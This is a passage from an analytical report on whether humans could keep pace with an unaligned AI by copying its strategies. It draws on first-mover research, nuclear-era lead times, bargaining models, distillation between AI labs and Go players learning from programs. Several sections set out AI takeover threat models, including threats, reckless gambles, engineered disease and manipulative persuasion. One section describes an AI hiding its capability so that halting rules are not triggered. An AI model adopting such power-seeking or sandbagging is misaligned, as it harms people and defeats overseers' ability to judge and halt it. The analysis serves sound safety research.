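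Copying late can do less harm when the leader's advantage is faster growth in resources. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investment firm that triples its money every year while its rival only doubles its own. At those rates, the AI in Christiano's example, which has 1% of the world's resources, would increase its resources relative to the human groups' by 50% each year. If they never copied it, it would overtake their combined resources in a little over 11 years. If they matched its growth rate after a delay, its share would stop rising from then on.

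| Years before humans match the AI's growth rate | The AI's final share of resources |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 37% |

Humans could therefore copy a single improvement several years late and still keep most of the world's resources. They do worse if the AI keeps finding better strategies. Suppose they always use the strategy the AI used *L* years earlier, and the AI's annual growth factor rises from *G*₀ to *G*₁ before levelling off. By the time humans also reach *G*₁, the AI's holdings have grown (*G*₁/*G*₀)^*L* times as much as theirs. If annual growth rises from 2-fold to 20-fold, the AI ends up with 1.8% of resources if humans are three months behind, 9% if they are one year behind, and 91% if they are three years behind.

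Sometimes copying does not help at all. Suppose the AI's annual growth factor rises by half every year, from 3 to 4.5 to 6.75, while humans stay one year behind, going from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The AI's resources still grow 50% relative to the humans' each year, and it overtakes them after the same 11 years. Growth could not accelerate like this for long, since by the end of those 11 years the AI's resources would be growing more than 100-fold a year, but a shorter burst could still do a lot of damage.

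### Moves that the second player cannot repeat

In the board game gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, a player who mirrors the opponent's moves is always one move behind. If the opponent completes a row, the game ends before the copier can mirror the winning move. Nash proved that the opening player wins Hex under perfect play, so his proof does not help the second player either.

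A leader pre-empts its rivals when it uses its head start to take away something they would need to do the same. It might buy the only good site for a port, sign up customers who would find it expensive to leave, or destroy the other side's weapons. Rivals may be unable to repeat such a move even if they understand it perfectly.

Business researchers have studied the milder kinds of pre-emption for decades. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, identified three ways a firm can benefit from being first: it can gain a lead in technology, acquire scarce assets before its rivals, and win customers who would find it difficult or expensive to switch. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

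The evidence that pioneers benefit overall is mixed. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) reviews studies that mostly found an advantage in market share. Even among money market funds, which are easy to copy, the first to enter a market had an average share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. Pioneers did less well on profits. One large study found that they earned more than followers for about 12 to 14 years, and less after that.

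The findings conflict most on survival. In a history of 36 product categories, 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of the firms that became early market leaders. Another review found no relationship between order of entry and long-term survival, and studies of foreign companies in China found that early entry reduced risk. In a sample of 45 products, network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average but helped large pioneers and those with radically new products.

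Some of the apparent advantage probably comes from poor data. Pioneers that failed early often disappeared from the records, so researchers mistook later, more successful firms for the first. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, a 1997 study found no advantage once it excluded market share as a measure and avoided several other weaknesses in earlier research. Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

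A change in technology can also give followers another chance. European companies that pioneered 2G mobile networks had higher market shares and profits than their rivals, but UCLA Anderson Review reports that both advantages disappeared when 3G arrived. But Samsung kept its lead through several generations of memory chips by reinvesting the high profits it made at the start of each one. It also had strong technical skills, so it is hard to tell how much being first contributed.

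This research gives people some reason to doubt that an AI could keep them out of a market just by entering it first. It is a poor guide to an AI that tries to take control by force, because pioneering companies are not usually much more capable than their followers, and the law stops them from disabling a competitor's factories. An AI that was first, more capable, and beyond the control of courts would have options that none of these companies had.

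### Lead times in strategic technology

Governments have had stronger reasons than companies to keep a lead or close a rival's. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) estimates how far apart the Soviet Union and the United States were in races to develop six technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 months |
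| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that followers typically lag the leader by a few months to a few years. He compares this lag with the length of a takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

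A takeoff of about a year is harder to judge. In Bostrom's example, an AI project takes nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later, the two projects overlap for half a year, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival's AI is doing most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom thinks this could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination.

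The atomic bomb shows that a long lead is not always decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, according to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. An attack might not have worked, because as late as 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 bombs and would have had to deliver them in slow bombers.

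In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by the researcher Katja Grace, one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Another thought that a 50% chance of destruction would deter a government from trying to seize world power, but might not deter an AI. An AI could also use its lead sooner, because it can copy itself as fast as it can obtain computers, whereas a government with a working bomb still has to manufacture an arsenal.

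In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a given lead is worth more when technology advances faster. He thinks that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points since the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 times as fast, a lead of three years might be enough, and at 100 times as fast, about four months might be. He puts the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, though he describes his case as an argument by analogy.

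Kokotajlo also explains how a leader could pull ahead of rivals that together innovate much faster. Each project can use its own innovations and any that others publish. Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a year and keeps them all secret, while nine rivals make ten each and publish half. The leader can use 57 innovations after one year and 285 after five, while each rival can use 50 and 250. The rivals could reverse this by sharing everything with one another and nothing with the leader, but Kokotajlo expects that to be difficult, because so much AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

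Researchers who model AI races often assume a value for finishing second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets that payoff at about zero, on the grounds that a superintelligent AI would soon dominate everything from research to warfare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that anyone will get so far ahead, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier and a well-funded rival may be able to steal the leader's model.

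### Strategies that pay one side better

A strategy can also be worth more to the AI than to humans even if both use it at the same time. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that an AI might gain power if everyone died, while humanity would not. It suggests that people could instead copy the AI's way of coming up with plans. That would help them find better strategies of their own, but they might still gain less from those strategies than the AI gains from its own.

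Several of the exceptions Christiano lists are of this kind, though he considers them all less important than a failure to build aligned AI.

An AI could threaten to destroy things that people value and it does not. Suppose humans have 99 units of resources and the AI has 1, and together they could have 110 by cooperating. If they split the extra 10 equally, humans get 104 and the AI gets 6. But suppose the AI could destroy half of what humans have if they did not reach a deal. Humans would then have only 49.5 without a deal, and splitting the gains from a deal equally would give them 79.25 and the AI 30.75. Humans could threaten to destroy everything the AI has, but it has only one unit to lose, so this would win back only half a unit.

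Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the same point with a formal model: bargaining guarantees people only what they would have without a deal, which may be less than they had before AI. If people were known to refuse to give in to threats, the AI would gain little by making them, but refusing is dangerous if the AI might carry out a threat anyway. It would be safer to keep the AI from getting the weapons.

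**Reckless gambles.** Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of giving its user control of everything and a 90% chance of destroying everything. An AI with 1% of the world's resources would raise its expected share to 10% by trying the plan, but humans with the other 99% would lower theirs to 10%. Since humans would lose by copying the gamble, they have to prevent the AI from taking it. Competition could also make people more reckless. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how countries may rush to deploy a dangerous technology because they expect a rival to benefit from it if they wait.

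**Air and food.** People need a liveable environment, so an AI could gain an advantage by releasing an engineered disease or damaging the ecosystems that supply their food. Christiano notes that machines have weaknesses too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. He thinks people could, as a last resort, be put into storage and revived once the danger had passed, though he says this will almost certainly not be necessary. Shelters, vaccines and stockpiles would be much more acceptable, but people would still have to put resources into them, and the AI would not.

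Persuasion can change an aligned AI's behaviour by changing what its users want, a weakness that an unaligned AI with a fixed goal does not have. People could protect themselves by communicating only in carefully controlled settings, but Christiano recognises that they may find it harder to isolate themselves from one another than to avoid physical danger. An aligned AI that was good enough at recognising manipulation could screen messages for it. Copying the unaligned AI's methods of persuasion would be a poor defence, because human groups would mostly use them to take influence from other humans.

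AIs may be able to state their goals precisely enough to agree on a compromise and build a successor that pursues it. Human groups usually have to set up an institution and then argue about who controls it. Human groups may also underbid one another when they sell to an AI. In Mohseni's model, identical groups that do this gain nothing from the deal, however badly the AI needs their product. A coalition that controlled the whole supply could demand more. Aligned AIs could help people negotiate such a coalition, and its members could refuse to sell too cheaply even if they disagreed about the long-run future.

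An AI may also care more about the distant future and save more for it. If it invested all of its 1% and humans invested only a tenth of their 99%, it would account for about 9% of total investment. Christiano thinks this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the rest of his argument. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of what the future might offer.

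### Whether a majority could prevent these moves

Keeping weapons from an AI, or stopping its gambles, depends on whether a majority can restrain a minority. In the 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, Christiano was sceptical that a small AI project could take what it wanted. He pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of world output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. He also thought people were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs without serious repercussions.

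He made an exception for sudden changes in which resources matter. If research on AI abruptly became far more valuable than everything else, for example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Humans who seemed to hold 99% of the world's resources might then find that most of what they held was no longer worth much.

Prevention can also start the conflict it is supposed to avoid. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which humans choose whether to trust an AI or strike first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI expects to gain from fighting, the only stable outcome is that both attack. An AI that expects humans to strike has more reason to fight, which gives humans more reason to strike.

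Mohseni identifies a related problem with rules that halt an AI once it becomes too capable. Such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to appear weaker than it is, even an aligned one that values being allowed to continue. If an AI loses little by hiding its capability and the hiding is hard to detect, tests no longer show which AIs are capable, and the majority does not know when to act. Mohseni therefore recommends that people not base the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

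### When a stronger AI would rather trade

If prevention failed, how a stronger AI treated people would depend on what it could gain from them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI with no concern for human welfare might not take everything. In the simplest version of Thompson's model, the AI buys what it wants because people would punish it for stealing. The threat of punishment works only if people would lose less by punishing the AI than by putting up with the theft.

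Thompson then removes the threat of punishment. If there are several rival AIs, people can move their production away from one that takes too much. If there is only one and nobody can escape, it may still prefer to tax people and leave them enough to keep working. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything now, *s* what it can take in each later period from people who have lost the incentive to produce, and *T* what it gets each period from a moderate tax. If *δ* is the value it puts on receiving something one period later, as a fraction of receiving it now, it prefers the tax when

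*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI chooses the tax as long as *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that training AI to care only about the near future could make it more likely to steal. Even an AI with only one chance to take what people have might pay them in advance if they refused to produce more than they needed to survive.

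The model is useful against the claim that a powerful, unaligned AI would necessarily destroy humanity, but it does little to support the copying argument. People who pay a permanent tax to an AI they can't resist have lost most of their influence over the future, even if they live fairly well.

Thompson's conclusion also depends on the AI continuing to want what people produce. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people can agree to leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

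(1 − *θ*) + *γ* > *x*.

Here *θ* is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help, *γ* is the fraction of its potential output that people could destroy in a conflict, and *x* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before. If people need 20% of resources, an AI that would lose 30% of its productivity without them could gain from such a deal, but one that would lose only 5% could gain only if people could also destroy more than 15% of its output.

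Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. Robots could take over making chips and generating power, and damage that would cripple a weak AI might be trivial to a stronger one. The assumption could be wrong, for instance if AI kept creating new tasks that only people could do. An AI with modest goals might also leave people alone because it had no use for their resources.

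If Mohseni is right, the best time to bargain is before people need to. An AI that still depends on them might accept limits on what it or its successors can take later, and people could halt its development if it refused. But the agreement would have to bind an AI that might later be able to outwit whoever enforced it. Without such an agreement, people who expect worse terms later have a reason to halt development now, even if both sides could have gained from continuing.

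## How closely AI developers follow one another

Companies that build AI models watch their rivals closely and copy much of what works. Outsiders can test most of the results, so AI development is the best current evidence on whether a follower can keep up with a leader that improves within months. Because the followers are capable organisations that do their own research, their record is closer to the best that copying can achieve than to what an unprepared follower could expect.

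Most measurements compare closed models, which developers run for customers without releasing the parameters, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Closed models have usually been ahead. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, although American firms release some too.

### Measuring a lag in months

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing the dates on which each first reached a given test score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

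Epoch AI, which publishes the index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged eight points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about seven points. The change is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, since the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 alone is 148.4 to 159.3.

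The latest figures come from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used a different index. Raschka found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 had been public for 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops only when a better open-weight model appears, so a figure from release day makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

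The lag also depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Another 2026 analysis covered 17 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and separated those with public questions from those whose owners try to keep them private.

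| What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Many skills, Epoch index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Many skills, Raschka's comparison, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A lag of a few months can mean a substantial difference in ability. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the leaders can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

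### Why followers can look closer than they are

Developers can practise for public tests. The questions may end up in a model's training data, and a developer that removes them can still train on very similar tasks. If practice adds five points to a follower's score on a test where the leaders improve by 1.25 points a month, the follower will look four months closer to them than it is. The researchers who compared the 17 benchmarks suspect that the gap is wider on real work than on private tests, because developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks tend to include.

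Private tests, by contrast, can overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' computers, where the models sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, which may have raised its models' scores. The true gap could therefore be less than eight to ten months, though these problems probably do not explain all of the difference between private and public test results.

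People who use the models report a similar gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but still preferred Fable for daily work, which they attribute partly to the software that Anthropic provides around the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, writes in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

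Release dates can also understate the gap, because a leader may hold a finished model longer than a follower does. If the leader waits *d* days between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits *f* days, the lag between their finished models is the lag between releases plus *d* − *f*. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for a recent Anthropic model. If the leader waits 114 days and the follower 14, a 64-day lag between releases means a 164-day lag between finished models.

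The right measure of lag depends on the question. The time since a model's release is a fair measure of how quickly a follower can match a model it can examine. People worried about an AI gaining power would need to know the lag behind the best model that exists, including any that its developer uses only internally.

### Whether followers are speeding up

Cloutier and colleagues divided recent progress into three eras, each of which began when a closed developer made a new approach work. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each era.

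In the first era, when developers mainly made models larger, an open-weight model caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, almost 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo was released. The second era began with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, and an open-weight model caught up with it in 8.5 months. The third era began with models that can carry out long tasks on a computer. An open-weight model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, but matching OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher, took six months.

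The time followers took to catch up roughly halved from one era to the next. But the average time between the leaders' releases also fell, from 213 days to 120 and then to 51. Catching up therefore took about 2.4 release intervals in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. This is only a rough check, because some releases are bigger advances than others, but it suggests that followers became faster mostly because the whole field did.

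In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. This is compatible with the halving, because the first model of an era is easier to match than the best model available by the time a follower has matched the first.

### How distillation works

A rival can learn from a closed model without obtaining its parameters. It trains its own model on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation.

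1. The developer collects questions that call for the skill it wants, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. It trains its own model, called the student, to predict each saved answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.
5. It often then has the student attempt new problems and rewards the correct attempts.

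The term originally had a narrower meaning, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *w* a probability *p*(*w*) and the student gives it *q*(*w*), training reduces

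−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*).

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token *w*\* that the teacher produced, so training reduces −log *q*(*w*\*) instead. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "cold" 70% of the time, "icy" 20% and "wet" 10%. The student can learn all three probabilities from one example if it is given them directly, but it needs many examples to estimate them from text alone.

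Even a small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model.

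Developers can also use a stronger model to remove errors from their training data or to grade the attempts of the model they are training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that grading matters most for work that is hard to check automatically, such as translating a large program into another programming language without breaking any of its features.

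### What the student learns

Early attempts to copy a leading model by training on its answers had discouraging results. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained fairly small open models on answers from ChatGPT. The copies mostly reproduced ChatGPT's confident style. Human raters often thought they were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed little improvement in knowledge or problem-solving outside the kinds of task the training examples covered.

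Later student models learned much more. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's worked solutions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
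| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher in mathematics and somewhat less close in science. The smallest still did well on MATH, but it had learned very little on GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25%. The students probably did better than those of 2023 because they started out stronger and saw full chains of reasoning, not just finished answers.

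Distillation can pass on tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words. A student model could learn to produce solutions like R1's without DeepSeek's engineers first working out how R1 found them. This is an important exception to the premise that a follower must understand what it copies, but it applies only to skills that show up in a model's answers. Like a copied file of parameters, those answers don't include the know-how needed to train the next model.

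### The dispute over Chinese progress

American officials and Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation explains. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne, they show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies have written software to automate it, and specialists prepare the training material. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to distil American models.

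A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents are not enough to settle this, because although they show that distillation is common, many describe training smaller models for particular tasks, not the strongest ones.

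Anthropic says that Chinese developers have come close only because of their talent, their use of loopholes in chip export controls, and distillation. It has accused four of them of collecting answers from its Claude models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another American think tank, lists the alleged totals as more than 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic sells these models and would benefit from tighter controls, but these quantities would be large enough to matter. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that an earlier total of 16 million exchanges came to at least 150 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train R1.

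The number of alleged exchanges is a poor measure of how much each company benefited. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of them, yet its R1 model brought Chinese models closer to the American frontier than they had been. DeepSeek may also have learned from other models, and Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects.

*Distillation Ain't What It Used to Be* (2026) makes the most detailed case against the official view. Its author works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. The paper argues that distilled answers mainly give a model a good starting point, while the big gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. DeepSeek trained one version of its reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that the method could work without distilled examples.

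A better starting point still saves a lot of computing. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000, it has only a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and it learns nothing from the problem if every attempt fails. If distilled examples raise its success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 96%. Without those examples, the model would need about 3,000 attempts for a similar chance. A developer with plenty of chips could run that many, but Chinese developers are short of chips.

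To measure the effect of distillation properly, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders lack the data to do this and that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do best on science and programming, which may be the easiest skills to distil, but their developers may also have prioritised those skills because they are useful. The public evidence supports the claim that distillation helped a good deal, but not that it was the main cause.

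### Published methods, staff and chips

Followers also learn from what leaders publish, and sometimes just from seeing that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing used for o1, though the figure for o1 is close to a guess.

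Staff who change employer take know-how with them, but this does not clearly favour followers. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller rivals and in the other direction, partly because the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, DeepSeek's founder reportedly chose to build its research team from people trained in China. A follower can therefore get close to the leader without hiring its staff.

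Followers also do original research. DeepSeek, for example, developed influential ways to make models cheaper to train and run. Like the manufacturers with strong absorptive capacity, a laboratory that does such work is better able to reproduce others' breakthroughs. But leaders can also adopt what followers publish, and a method that makes both sides twice as efficient doesn't change the gap between them.

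Of the things a follower lacks, computing power is the hardest to get. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. American export controls also limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

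Chinese companies have built strong models despite a shortage of chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips to train one good model and still have too few to run many experiments or serve many customers. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the computing that research requires.

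Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If it cut the requirement to a quarter, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would in effect shrink to 2.5-fold. The leader could widen the gap again by using more of its own AI to do research.

### If the leader slowed down or closed access

A lag of four months does not show what would happen if the leader changed its behaviour. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own computing, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and answers distilled from American models. Two followers with the same lag could depend on such outside sources to very different degrees.

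A variant of the models of catch-up growth shows why this matters. Measure progress in months of advance at the leader's present speed. Each month, a follower advances by *h* through its own work and closes a fraction *c* of its lag, *L*, by copying. The lag changes at the rate

d*L*/d*t* = 1 − *h* − *cL*,

so it settles at (1 − *h*)/*c*. A self-reliant follower with an *h* of 0.8 and a *c* of 0.05 will be four months behind. So will a dependent one for which both are 0.2.

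| What the leader does | Self-reliant follower | Dependent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | Stays 4 months behind | Stays 4 months behind |
| Halves its speed | Catches up in about 10 months | Lag falls towards 1.5 months |
| Stops | Catches up in about 4.5 months | Catches up in about 8 months |
| Ends all copying but keeps its speed | 6.4 months behind after a year | 13.6 months behind after a year |

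Nobody knows the real values of *h* and *c*. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* predicts that Chinese developers would cope well without American models, which implies that they are fairly self-reliant. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies. The US official's view implies much greater dependence.

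A leader would find it hard to end all copying. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers. Once one follower has learned a skill and published its model, others can distil that model without querying the leader's. Keeping new models private would be more effective, but the leader would lose the sales.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down and still keep its advantage. He thinks its lead of a few months is unreliable, because distillation or theft could suddenly erase much of it, whereas its nine-to-one advantage in computing would last longer. By his estimate, a leading American developer with about 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable, roughly as expected if research speed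 grew with the square root of computing power. The United States could therefore use part of its advantage for safety and later speed up again, if it kept its lead in chips.

### Following a stronger AI with a weaker one

People who relied on their own AI to keep up with an unaligned one would have more computing than their rival, an advantage that Chinese developers lack. In Christiano's example, they hold 99% of the world's resources, presumably including most of its chips. If the square-root pattern held that far, 99 times the computing would make their research about ten times as fast as the AI's. But this assumes that both sides have equally capable AI and that human groups pool their chips. A weaker AI would get less research out of each chip, and no evidence shows how much less when the gap in ability is wide.

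Humans trying to copy a more capable AI would also lose much of the help that today's followers get. AI companies sell their models' answers to millions of customers, publish some of their methods and lose staff to competitors. An unaligned AI could answer as few questions as possible, or give useful answers only when it benefited. People might still collect some of its work if it had to trade with them or ran on computers they controlled.

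Training an aligned AI on an unaligned AI's answers would be risky. The unaligned AI could slant its answers in ways that reviewers miss, and the aligned AI would learn the slant. The risk is smaller for mathematics or short programs, where a checker can test the result, than for advice on politics or strategy. But an aligned AI that learned only from checkable answers could fall behind in the skills that matter most in a contest for influence.

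In all of these cases, the copy was another AI model. The engineers who followed o1 did not themselves learn to solve the problems it could solve, and distillation would not have helped them.

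## What people have learned from AI systems stronger than themselves

Most followers in the historical cases had a gap in knowledge. The Glasgow physicists and the Soviet bomber engineers lacked something the leader knew, and once they learned it they could do similar work. A follower has a gap in ability if it would still fall short after learning everything the leader could teach. For example, a person can know every rule a calculator uses and still never multiply as fast.

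People copying a more capable AI would probably face gaps in both knowledge and computing power. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of an AI's superhuman skill: computing power, new ways of reasoning about what people already know, and knowledge that people do not have. People might learn from the new reasoning and knowledge, but nobody can give a human brain the computing power of a machine.

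Board games provide the most direct evidence on how much people can learn from stronger AI systems. Programs have played better than any human for years, professional players have strong reasons to study them, and a program can score every move a person makes.

### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

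For *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and co-authors used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also began to play more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became better. The researchers ran several tests, and memorisation of the programs' moves did not seem to fully explain the changes.

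What the players could see of the programs made a large difference. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. They had the program Leela Zero choose a move in each position and then measured

gap = *V*(program's move) − *V*(player's move),

where *V* is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move. If the estimate is 54% after the program's move and 50% after the player's, the gap is four percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points.

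For 19 months after Lee Sedol's defeat, professional Go players could study AlphaGo's games but could not query the program. The gap between their play and the AI's hardly changed. In October 2017 anyone could download Leela Zero, which showed candidate moves, each move's chance of winning, and the likely continuation of the game. The gap then fell markedly, but only in each player's first 50 moves. From the 51st to the 140th, players did no better than before AlphaGo.

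South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and some professional players had no access to the programs during that time. Those players did not improve, while players with access did. The soldiers probably also had less time to practise, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's reasoning and not merely from its actions. That may be right, but players also had more material to learn from. AlphaGo left a limited number of games to study, including about 70 against professionals, whereas Leela Zero would analyse any position a player gave it, including the player's own mistakes. Leela Zero also never explained in words why a move was good. These players' experience therefore shows the value of being able to consult a stronger AI as often as one likes.

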